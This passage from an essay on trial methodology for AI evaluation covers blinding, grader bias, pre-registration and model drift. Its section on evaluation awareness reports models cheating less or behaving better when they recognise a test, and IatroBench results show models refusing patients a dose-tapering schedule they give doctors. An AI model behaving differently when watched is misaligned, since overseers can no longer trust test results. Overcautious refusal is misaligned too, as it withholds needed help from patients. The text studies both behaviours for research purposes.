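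In a *withdrawal design*, researchers recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily and randomly assign some of them to stop or cut down. If heavy use causes loneliness, those who cut down should become less lonely than those who carry on. The trial in which researchers paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants used a version of this design. Distress at losing the chatbot could hide an early benefit, so researchers need to follow people long enough for the distress to pass. Someone who depends on the chatbot may need to cut down gradually under supervision. Stopping also may not undo the effects of heavy use, since a friendship that faded during a year of it won't necessarily return.

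The rarest harms may show up only in surveillance after release, when millions of people use the product. Druart and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement in October 2025 that 1.2 million users a week disclosed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. That figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the thoughts, because many of these people would have had them anyway. A provider could get a fair comparison by releasing an update to a random half of its users first, and it would easily have the 23,500 people per arm from the earlier example. Getting consent would be harder, because accepting an update isn't agreeing to an experiment. The provider would also need a better outcome measure than the number of crisis messages, because people may confide more in a chatbot they trust without being in crisis more often.

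## Who can be blinded, and to what?

In a drug trial, identical pills can blind patients, doctors and assessors at once, so their hopes and expectations can't affect the results. People using a chatbot usually know that they are, so researchers have to consider blinding separately for each role in the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the blinding status of participants, administrators, graders and analysts. Language models also complicate blinding because they often do the grading, and the model being tested may recognise the test.

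### Participants who know they have AI

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that researchers often can't blind participants to whether they are using AI, because participants converse with it openly and the conversation is central to the task. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from what participants expect AI to do. They may attempt more if they expect good help, or become discouraged if they don't have it. Blinding the graders helps only partly, because these expectations may already have affected the work being graded.

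Paskov and colleagues describe a choice between treating expectation as a bias to remove and treating it as part of realistic AI use. I think the right choice depends on what the study is meant to estimate. An employer who wants to know what will happen when staff get a chatbot should include expectation, because the staff will know they have the chatbot, while a researcher who wants to know how good the model's advice is should remove it. Even the employer should be careful, because enthusiasm for a new tool may fade within months.

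Participants' expectations probably distort their opinions more than their performance. The programmers in METR's trial expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had, although it had slowed them down. A trial that can't blind its participants should therefore not rely on their own view of how well they did.

Researchers can usually still hide which model, version or safety setting participants are using, as the Oxford team did with its three models. Blinding can fail if a participant asks the chatbot its name, notices its speed, or gets a refusal that another version would not have given. A system prompt can keep the chatbot from revealing its name, and a fixed delay can mask differences in speed. Refusals are harder to hide because they are part of what a safety setting does.

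Researchers can also measure the effect of expectation by varying what they tell people independently of what they give them. Psychologists call this a *balanced placebo design*. The scores here are invented.

| | Told it is the old model | Told it is the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Has the old model | 60 | 63 |
| Has the new model | 65 | 68 |

The new model adds 5 points and the label adds 3. If all participants knew which version they had, researchers would compare 60 with 68 and attribute all 8 points to the model. Separating the two effects with this design requires researchers to deceive half the participants, so they need ethical approval and must explain the deception afterwards.

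### A placebo for a conversation

If the AI comes with a better screen layout than the comparison group has, a trial may measure the effect of the layout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the comparison group a placeholder interface that is identical except that the AI features don't work. This rules out the layout as an explanation for a difference between the groups, but it doesn't blind anybody.

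A *sham chatbot* converses but lacks the ingredient that researchers think is effective. The sham for a therapy chatbot might chat about daily life for the same number of minutes without using any therapeutic technique. An *active comparator* is a treatment with real content, such as a self-help course or an older model. Using one shows whether the new chatbot works better than an alternative, which is often more useful to know, but not how much of the benefit comes from expectation.

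Druart and colleagues argue that a control may need to match a chatbot's appearance, notifications and level of interaction, as well as the time and attention it gives people. A dull control makes the chatbot's benefit look too large, while a control that contains something effective can hide a real benefit.

Kirk's trial, for example, suggested that conversations about UK policy were themselves beneficial. They seem like a reasonable placebo for conversations about feelings, but a researcher who used them that way might have concluded that the emotional conversations were harmful.

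Researchers must decide what the active ingredient is before they can design a sham. A drug's active ingredient is a molecule, but a chatbot's could be the advice, the attention, the feeling of being understood, or the act of writing a problem down. Each sham can remove only some of these, so a trial may need several shams.

Druart and colleagues plan to review the controls used in trials of patient-facing chatbots from January 2023 onward. Two reviewers will independently classify each control and judge whether it suits the study's aim. The team will also check whether some kinds of control are associated with more positive results. It published the protocol in March 2026 and had not started full screening at submission. The review won't combine effect sizes, so it can't estimate how much of a typical chatbot's benefit is a placebo effect.

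The protocol distinguishes a *placebo response*, which is any change after a placebo, from a *placebo effect*, which is the part of that change caused by expectation or conditioning. To tell the two apart, a trial needs a third arm with no chatbot, because people often recover without help.

### Hiding the source from human graders

Graders are much easier to blind than participants. A researcher removes file names, timestamps and other metadata, copies every answer into the same plain format, and shuffles the order. The graders should have no other part in the study. Analysts can work with arms labelled X and Y until they finish the analysis.

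Length and layout are harder to standardise because they can reveal an answer's source but may also help the reader. Cutting every answer to 200 words makes the grading fairer but removes whatever made the longer answers better. One solution is to have blinded experts grade the content of the standardised versions and have users rate the originals separately.

A model's style can remain after all this, because training gives each model habits of word choice, sentence structure and tone that show even in plain text. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked six models to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. All six rated the conversations generated by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the generating model explained 11.25% of the variance in the ratings, mainly through its writing style rather than the topics. People may notice less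 than these models did.

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess which arm each answer came from. Suppose raters see 200 answers, half from each arm, and guess correctly for 130 of them. That is 65%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 72%, which is better than chance. But they may have guessed well without recognising the AI's style, because they assumed that good answers come from the AI and its answers really were better. Researchers should therefore ask what each guess was based on. Using separate raters for the guessing is also safer, because asking graders to guess draws their attention to the source.

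Researchers should also measure how closely the graders agree. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum intraclass correlation, for example 0.70, which here means that 70% of the variance in scores comes from differences between the answers. Good agreement doesn't prove that the blinding worked, because graders who all recognise and dislike AI prose will also agree.

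### When the grader is a model

Model graders are cheap, but they have biases of their own. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers for which the correct verdict was a tie. The table shows how often each grader chose the longer or more formatted answer, minus how often it chose the other one. Markdown is a simple code for headings, bold text and lists.

| Grader | Longer answer | Markdown formatting |
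|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

A value of +0.76 means that a model using markdown would win 88% of comparisons against a model giving the same content without it, counting a tie as half a win. The length test used only 50 pairs, so its small negative values could be due to chance. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, which suggests that most of the graders' preference is bias. All five graders are old, and newer ones may differ.

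*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of its place in the order. Soumik found almost none (0.04 or less), but he showed the grader two identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Order may matter more when two answers differ but are about equally good. He cites the JudgeSense benchmark, where eight of nine graders always chose answer A. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested graders that handle images as well as text, found that sensitivity to order varied widely.

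The standard remedy is to grade each pair twice with the order swapped. Averaging the two verdicts cancels a constant position bias, but it doesn't remove biases about length or formatting, because those features stay with the answer when the order changes. Using several graders helps only if their biases differ. Averaged over Soumik's five graders, the bias towards markdown is still +0.53.

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to favour its own output. *MM-JudgeBias* also found it, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rate its own text higher because that text is better. To check for this, blinded people can judge the same pairs. If a model prefers its own answers in 65% of pairs and people prefer those answers in 58%, the 7-point gap is evidence of bias.

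Researchers should also hide model names from graders. *BiasScope* (2026) describes graders scoring identical content differently when it carries a well-known model's name, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels can push scores in either direction. A grader from an unrelated model family is safer, because *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a model's bias toward its own output can extend to related models.

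These precautions help, but human graders are still needed. Soumik raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, by combining swapped order with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Researchers should ask blinded human graders to score a random sample of the study's own outputs, then compare their scores with the model's separately in each arm. If the model scores both arms too low by the same amount, the difference between them is unaffected, but if it scores only the plain-text arm too low, it can produce a false difference.

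### When the tested model recognises the test

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises from cues in its input that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Later measurements are often higher, but they depend heavily on the method.

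The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in similar cases from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. This method would miss any case where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

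Researchers can instead ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. The choice of transcripts may explain some of this accuracy, since 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones. But using only that difference to tell them apart would score just 0.60. If the models answered honestly, their scores are an upper limit on what they would notice unprompted, because they were asked directly.

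Developers can also look inside the model for signs of test awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked such signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

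That objection matters because the direction of the effect isn't obvious. Hsu and Arnesen's models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Nobody randomised those guesses, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted their success rate substantially in opposite directions.

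A quick experiment posted on a forum found that mentioning a test had a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about purpose.

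Other results are mixed too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the Apollo and OpenAI study, in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a study of open models in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect for each model and test.

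An invented example shows how awareness of being tested can make a new version of a model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Both versions misbehave in 1% of cases when they think they are in a test and 10% when they don't. Both mistake 10% of real conversations for tests, but the new version is much better at recognizing actual tests.

| | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
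|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| New version | 80% | 2.8% | 9.1% |

The new version looks almost three times as safe, although nothing has changed for users. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. If the model mentions only half of the tests it recognises, the new version's rate in the remaining runs is 4.0%, still less than half the true figure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model too often voiced awareness of being tested.

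### Realistic tests and the limits of the patient analogy

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Researchers get the user's permission, remove identifying details, delete the last reply, and have the tested model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this leaves a clue, because the earlier replies keep the style of the model that wrote them. The clue remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the tested model.

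Tests of agents also need simulated tools, such as a file system or a search engine, that respond consistently. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers should therefore also compare test results with the model's behaviour in deployment. This can reveal a difference even when nobody knows which cue caused it, but it requires similar cases in both settings. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that their cases matched only approximately.

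A model that recognises a test is more like a worker who behaves differently when an inspector visits than a patient who knows he has the real drug. The model may recognise the test equally well in every arm, whereas the patient knows which arm he is in. If recognition shifts the rate in both arms by the same amount, the rates are wrong but the difference between them is still correct.

Unlike a patient, a model can also start afresh each time, so researchers can run it with and without a sentence about testing and measure what the sentence changes. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also try to suppress its reaction to being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved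 in tests as it did with real users. The method might work less well on a model that acquired this reaction in ordinary training, rather than through deliberate training like this.

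## What does pre-registration add when a model can be queried at will?

*Selective analysis*, or p-hacking, means running or analysing a study in several reasonable ways and reporting only the one that gives the desired result. Thomas and colleagues give the example of Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University, which became famous for findings about eating habits. Investigators later found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until an effect appeared, and 18 of its papers were retracted.

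If an effect doesn't exist, eleven independent tests for it at the usual 5% threshold have a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of producing at least one false positive. Tests on the same data overlap, so the actual chance is usually lower, but a researcher with a language model can run hundreds of tests in an afternoon.

Language models also make a false result harder to expose. Suppose a researcher asks a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a diet programme, and rewords the prompt until the answer is yes. In ordinary data, a false positive comes from chance, so a larger sample will usually remove it. Here the wording may bias every answer in the same direction, in which case adding diaries only makes the wrong result more statistically significant. Anyone who reruns the prompt on the same model will probably get the same result.

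### What a time stamp proves

Pre-registration guards against selective analysis because researchers file their hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before the data exist. This is easy to arrange in a human trial, since nobody can know how participants will behave before recruiting them. With a released model, a researcher can try 50 prompts on Monday, register the best one on Tuesday and run the registered experiment on Wednesday. The registration then predates the official data, but the researcher chose the plan after seeing what results it gives.

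Ordinary registration still lets readers see how many outcomes the researcher planned to measure and whether the analysis changed after filing. Registration forms also usually ask whether any data exist yet, so a researcher who wants to hide earlier queries has to lie about them instead of just leaving them out. But outsiders still have to take the researcher's word for what happened before the filing.

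### What the plan has to fix

Thomas and colleagues offer a template for AsPredicted, a website where researchers register studies by answering a few short questions. The table combines their advice with the sources of variation found in earlier experiments.

| Part of the plan | What to write down | What a vague plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact snapshot (a fixed version that the provider undertakes not to alter), or a rule for choosing a future model | Reporting whichever version gives the better result |
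| Prompts | The full text, including the system prompt, and the number of items in each prompt | Rewording until the result appears |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other limits on the choice of tokens, and the maximum length of an answer | Changing the settings or cutting answers short |
| Runs | The number of runs per prompt and how to combine them | Stopping when the average looks right |
| Parsing | The rule that turns text into a score | Picking the rule that gives the best score (in Singh's test, the rule alone more than doubled accuracy) |
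| Exclusions | What to do with empty or unreadable answers, and when to drop a model | Discarding inconvenient answers |
| Grader | The people or model, their instructions, and a check of their accuracy | Choosing the more favourable grader |
| Primary outcome and test | One formula, one statistical test and one threshold | Picking the best of many outcomes |

Thomas's team filled in the exclusion rule for its own study as follows. If an answer didn't contain exactly one permitted label, the software ran the prompt once more with the same settings and dropped the item if the second answer also failed. The rule also excluded any model that gave unusable answers more than half the time.

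### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers can try out even a complete plan before registering it. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company developing a model can tune a prompt to it before its release. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. It can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, so researchers don't have to use a poor model just because it came out next.

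The team tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was zero. The team counted a result as rigged if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI. In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The team counted a result as rigged if a model chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

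The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations included leading hints, solved examples, a very high temperature and prompts with ten items at once. Fourteen of the models came out before the team registered its plan on 25 March 2026, and the other six later.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged results (one model with one configuration) | 23 | 44 |
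| Same configuration failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The first eligible model after registration was Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had produced rigged results on GPT-5.4, the model released just before it, and six of the seven failed on Grok 4.20. This is a small test. Even if the seven results were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 49% to 97%, and they all come from the same pair of models. GPT-5.4 was also not on the registered list of earlier models. Using it departed from the registration but did not inflate the failure rate, because the published figures show that all five configurations that had produced rigged results on GPT-5.3 would also have failed on Grok 4.20.

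A cheat might register the configuration that gave the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of rigged results under either strategy. When the team considered one company's models at a time, the protocol blocked at least half, though some of these groups were very small. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When the team resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

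A figure of 73% blocked means little without knowing how often an untuned configuration gives a false result. In the diary task, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) reached the 53% threshold. Configurations that had reached it on one model did so again on the next in 27% of cases, so the protocol left a cheat almost no advantage from tuning on the old model. The remaining false results come largely from the low threshold, which a fair coin tossed 100 times would reach 31% of the time. A one-sided test of 100 pairs would require 59% for statistical significance. Only two results reached that level, and neither configuration reached it on the next model.

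Waiting for the next model can't remove a bias that several models share, and in the peer-review task some of the bias did carry over. A rigged configuration worked again on the next model in 26% of cases, compared with 12% for all configurations. Four of the six that worked again presented ten reviews in one prompt, a format that led three successive models from Google and Anthropic to label more human reviews as AI.

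Delaying a study without registering it would not give the same protection, because the researcher could search again on the new model. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a rigged result under at least one of the 11 configurations.

### When the question is about one existing model

The protocol protects general claims, such as the claim that many peer reviews are written by AI or that language models tend to flatter their users. It can't help a hospital that has to decide this month whether to buy a particular chatbot, or a regulator investigating a product already on the market. A result from the next model would be about a different product. If a fault doesn't reappear in it, the original finding may have been false, or the developer may have fixed the fault.

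Registering a study before a model's release is not enough when the researchers are the developer's own staff or outsiders with early access, because they can query the model for weeks before then. They would have to register before they got access, and the date of access is much harder for anyone else to verify than a release date.

When the model is already available, researchers can hold back a set of test items until they have fixed the plan. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. They chose the settings for each method on development data, wrote down their claims, and only then evaluated the methods once on a frozen test set. Models' descriptions of how they would behave correlated at only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but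 asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well, at 0.28.

A frozen test set prevents researchers from picking a comparison because it looked good on the test data. But Blandfort and Pawar built their tests from public benchmarks and held the frozen set themselves, so readers have to trust that they didn't look at it beforehand. This safeguard would be stronger if an outside organisation wrote new items and ran the registered plan on them. New participants serve the same purpose in a human trial, so ordinary registration works well for those trials even if the model is old.

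### A registered plan and what became of it

IatroBench, Gringras's test of whether models withhold medical information that patients need, is an example of pre-registration. Gringras, a physician, registered eight hypotheses on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, before collecting the main data. Six models each answered 60 clinical scenarios ten times, giving 3,600 answers. The main measure, omission harm, ranges from 0 (the answer gives the user a workable way forward) to 4 (the model completely refuses to engage).

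One of the 22 pairs of patient and doctor questions concerns a patient who has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. In all five graded answers to the patient, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave a psychiatrist one in all five. Averaged across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors (p = 0.003).

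Gringras published a table comparing the plan with the analysis. These are the departures that matter most.

| Registered plan | What Gringras did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade every main answer with the main grader and leave out pilot data | Graded 245 of the 3,600 main answers and added 540 from a pilot | More than two-thirds of the scores come from the pilot |
| Use no system prompt | Added "You are a helpful AI assistant." | Unknown |
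| Test each model for omission harm using scenario averages, without empty answers | Used individual answers and gave empty ones the worst score | Six of six models met the criterion instead of five |
| Test the patient–doctor gap in each model separately | Added a test of the average over five models | The added test was significant, as were three of the five separate ones |
| Check the main grader against physicians and revise its instructions if agreement was poor | Compared the physicians with a different grader | The main grader's severity remains unconfirmed |

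The missing check is the most serious departure. The main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the tested models. When it graded its own answers, the gap between patients and doctors was 0.65 points. With a second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, the gap was 0.06 for Opus and 0.83 for Llama 4. Both graders' scores show a gap on average, but which model accounts for most of it depends on the grader.

Only seven answers have scores from the main grader and both physicians. The grader's average for them was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Part of that difference arises because the physicians used the second grader's scoring rules. Under those rules, an answer with one workable next step can't score above 1, so a refusal that sends the patient to an emergency department is scored as almost harmless. Gringras sees this as a flaw in the rules. It could also mean that the main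 grader is too harsh, which the registered check could have shown.

The exclusion rule determined the direction of one result. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, nearly always after using up the 2,048 tokens allowed for an answer. When these blanks were scored as the worst possible omission, the model seemed to treat doctors worse than patients by 0.52 points. When they were excluded, as the plan specified, it treated patients worse by 0.41 points.

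Registration also keeps failed predictions on record. Gringras had ranked the models by how much safety training they seemed to have had and predicted that the gap would be larger in models with more. The correlation across the five models tested was only 0.10, although with so few models the test could have detected only a nearly perfect relationship. Without the registered prediction, Gringras could easily have left this result out and presented the large gap in Opus as the effect of safety training.

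Registration didn't prevent ordinary mistakes. Gringras did not keep the full grading records for the 245 main answers, so nobody can recalculate some of the results. Earlier versions of the paper also compared the two graders using scores of different answers to the same questions. Still, the published plan lets readers judge how much each departure from it matters.

### Hashed plans and public registries

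Some researchers lock their plan with a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a different code. Zhang (2026) used this method in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which tests whether models can work out the laws of imaginary worlds, such as one where a steady push produces a steady speed. The hashed file contained the predictions, the exact prompts, the criteria for passing and the scripts for judging answers. Each time Zhang saved a change to the project, software recalculated the hash and rejected the change if the plan no longer matched. To correct a flaw in the plan, Zhang had to issue a new version and keep the old one.

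A hashed plan usually fixes more detail than a registry entry written in ordinary prose. But the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed, not when it was written. An author who controls the project's files can edit the plan, calculate a new hash and rewrite the project's history, or prepare five hashed plans and publish only one. Zhang's aim of making such changes "impossible rather than merely discouraged" therefore requires someone else to hold a dated copy of the hash.

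A third-party registry supplies that date. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted also flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes registrations public after a delay. These features make it harder to file many plans and reveal only the successful one. Researchers can get the benefits of both methods by depositing the hash, or the hashed file itself, in a public registry.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, combined the two for the last of four studies on harnesses (the prompts, token limits and rules for reading answers that surround a model). They failed to record one required set of hashes before the first replication run, so they downgraded all that study's results from confirmatory to descriptive. Gringras departed further from the registered plan but still lists the two main hypotheses as supported. Xu and Chen's rule is severe, since a missed hash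 doesn't make a result false, but it prevents researchers from seeing the results before they decide which departures count.

Xu and Chen's project began with an error that no registration would have caught. An automated search had found a harness that seemed to improve a model's score, and the gain held up on new questions. An audit then showed that the software had been sending the model each question's correct answer, disguised as an earlier reply in the conversation. The replication had used the same software, so it repeated the fault. When Xu and Chen later planted defects, a replication reproduced the distorted result in 9 of 20 cases. Simple checks are better at finding such faults. Researchers can read the exact text the model received and compare its score with the score for always giving the same answer.

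### What researchers should report

Readers can judge a departure from the pre-registered plan only if the published report contains enough detail. Several standards specify what to include, but each covers a different kind of study.

| Standard | Kind of study | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Protocols for clinical trials of AI, written before the trial | Intended use, input data, how people interact with the system, and plans for updates |
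| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of completed clinical trials of AI | 14 items beyond the usual checklist, covering matters such as the system's version, training data and updates |
| STREAM (2025) | Developers' reports of benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks | The threat, scoring, model version, active safeguards, uncertainty, human comparison and interpretation |
| The 33 guidelines (2026) | Trials that randomise people's access to AI, in any field | Design, analysis and openness |

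The descriptions of SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI come from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which contains the 33 guidelines. The paper objects that the two medical standards assume a fixed treatment, clinical outcomes and established regulators. Its own guidelines rest on five principles. Four are the kinds of validity described earlier, and the fifth is that other people should be able to see, repeat and check what researchers did. Each guideline comes with a reason, instructions and supporting evidence.

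The paper supports its fifth principle with evidence from other sciences. It cites research in which only about half of published social and behavioural findings replicated with new data, and only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original result. About a quarter of articles contained substantial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code.

The guidelines' strict threshold for new causal claims, p < 0.005, reduces the share of positive findings that are false. Suppose one in ten tested effects is real and the studies have 80% power. Among 1,000 tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, 80 real effects and 45 false ones would be significant, so 36% of the positive findings would be false. At 0.005, there would be only 4.5 false positives, or about 5% of positive findings. Keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants.

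A stricter threshold also reduces the risk of a false alarm from repeated tries. Eleven independent tries have about a 5% chance of producing one at a threshold of 0.005, compared with 43% at 0.05. But a stricter threshold does little about a biased prompt. If a wording makes a model choose the later diary in 60% of cases when the true rate is 50%, the result from 1,000 diaries will pass any ordinary threshold.

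*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed with 23 experts, is a standard for judging how well developers report a test rather than how good the test is. Under this standard, a report should state what result would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. It should also state how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. The main standard does not cover human uplift trials, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on them.

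None of the four standards fits IatroBench or Mount Sinai's triage test, because these experiments don't randomise people or involve chemical or biological weapons. For such experiments, the registration template from Thomas's team is the closest substitute. Any checklist also depends on honest answers, and Thomas's team cites evidence that checklists based only on self-reporting have limited effect.

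### Results that nobody sees

A study can follow every item on a checklist and still mislead if its sponsor ran three studies and published only one. Suppose a chatbot is harmful and each trial has a 50% chance of detecting the harm. A developer that runs three trials has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one reassuring result. Registering each trial publicly before it starts would leave a record of the two unpublished ones, provided journals and regulators refused to rely on unregistered trials.

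McCaslin and colleagues describe subtler forms of selection. A developer may report only tests run with safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. In tests of general ability, companies have tried several variants of a model on a benchmark, or compared a new model with competitors' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues also cite examples from older industries. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and tobacco companies funded sympathetic scientists.

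AI developers have similar incentives, though these precedents don't show that they distort their trials. OpenAI staff took part in the four-week trial of ChatGPT and loneliness, and Amazon took part in the study of weapons plans. Excluding developers altogether would be a mistake, because often only they can supply usage records or a version of the model without safeguards. Outside researchers can protect themselves by registering the plan before the work starts, keeping control of the data and analysis, and getting a contractual right to publish whatever they find. Their report should also state who paid for the study, who supplied the model, and who could have delayed or stopped publication.

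When developers withhold details that could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. The same body could also receive the plan and the decision threshold before the trial begins. It could then confirm, without revealing the task, that the developer had not changed the threshold after seeing the result.

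Outside checkers can recalculate the statistics from the original data, which catches coding errors, or run the registered prompts again to see whether the result holds up. Neither check would have caught the leaked answers in Xu and Chen's project, which were discovered only when somebody examined what the software was sending to the model. Outside checkers therefore need the full inputs and raw answers as well as the scores. Zhang released the prompts, the models' responses and the judges' verdicts, while Gringras provides raw answers only on request.

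## What happens to a trial when the model changes?

A registered plan can name the exact model that participants will use, but the provider can still change or withdraw that model before the trial ends. Of their nine problems, Paskov and colleagues class only poor intervention fidelity as specific to language models. One interviewee ran into it while still planning a study. At first, the publicly available models would run code and install Python tools. Later, "the same exact model" refused far more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

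### What can change behind a name

Providers announce some changes, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. A change is harder to spot when the model's name stays the same. The provider can point a name ending in "latest" to a new version at any time. A snapshot has a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and should stay the same. But according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), even a snapshot can drift when the provider runs it in a different configuration but still considers it the same model. The paper distinguishes this from swapping one model for another.

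Sometimes only a system prompt, filter or tool changes. In 2025, Grok ran with a modified system prompt on the social network X in three incidents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

The provider may also retire a snapshot during a trial. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying users a few days later after users complained. A trial that relied on GPT-4o in the app would have lost access to the model it was testing that week.

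### One estimate for two models

Suppose a trial recruits the same number of people each week for eight weeks and assigns half of each week's recruits to use a model. For the first four weeks, the model raises scores by 10 points. Then an update makes it refuse many requests, and for the last four weeks it raises scores by only 2 points. If the update reaches everyone on the same day, the two groups remain comparable, and the trial's estimated effect is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 points.

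The 6-point estimate is correct for the effect of having access to this service during those eight weeks, but neither version of the model has an effect of 6 points. A buyer choosing today needs the current version's effect, which is 2 points. The estimate also depends on the recruitment schedule. It would be 8 points for the same two versions if three-quarters of the participants had been recruited before the update.

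If a model update affects a larger share of one arm than the other, it biases the comparison between them. In a hypothetical trial, everyone has the model and half the people also get training in how to use it. The model raises scores by 10 points before the update and by 2 points after it. The training has no effect, but it takes time to prepare, so 80% of the untrained people take part before the update and 80% of the trained people take part after it. The untrained arm gains 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points from the model and the trained arm gains 3.6, so the training appears to lower scores by 4.8 points.

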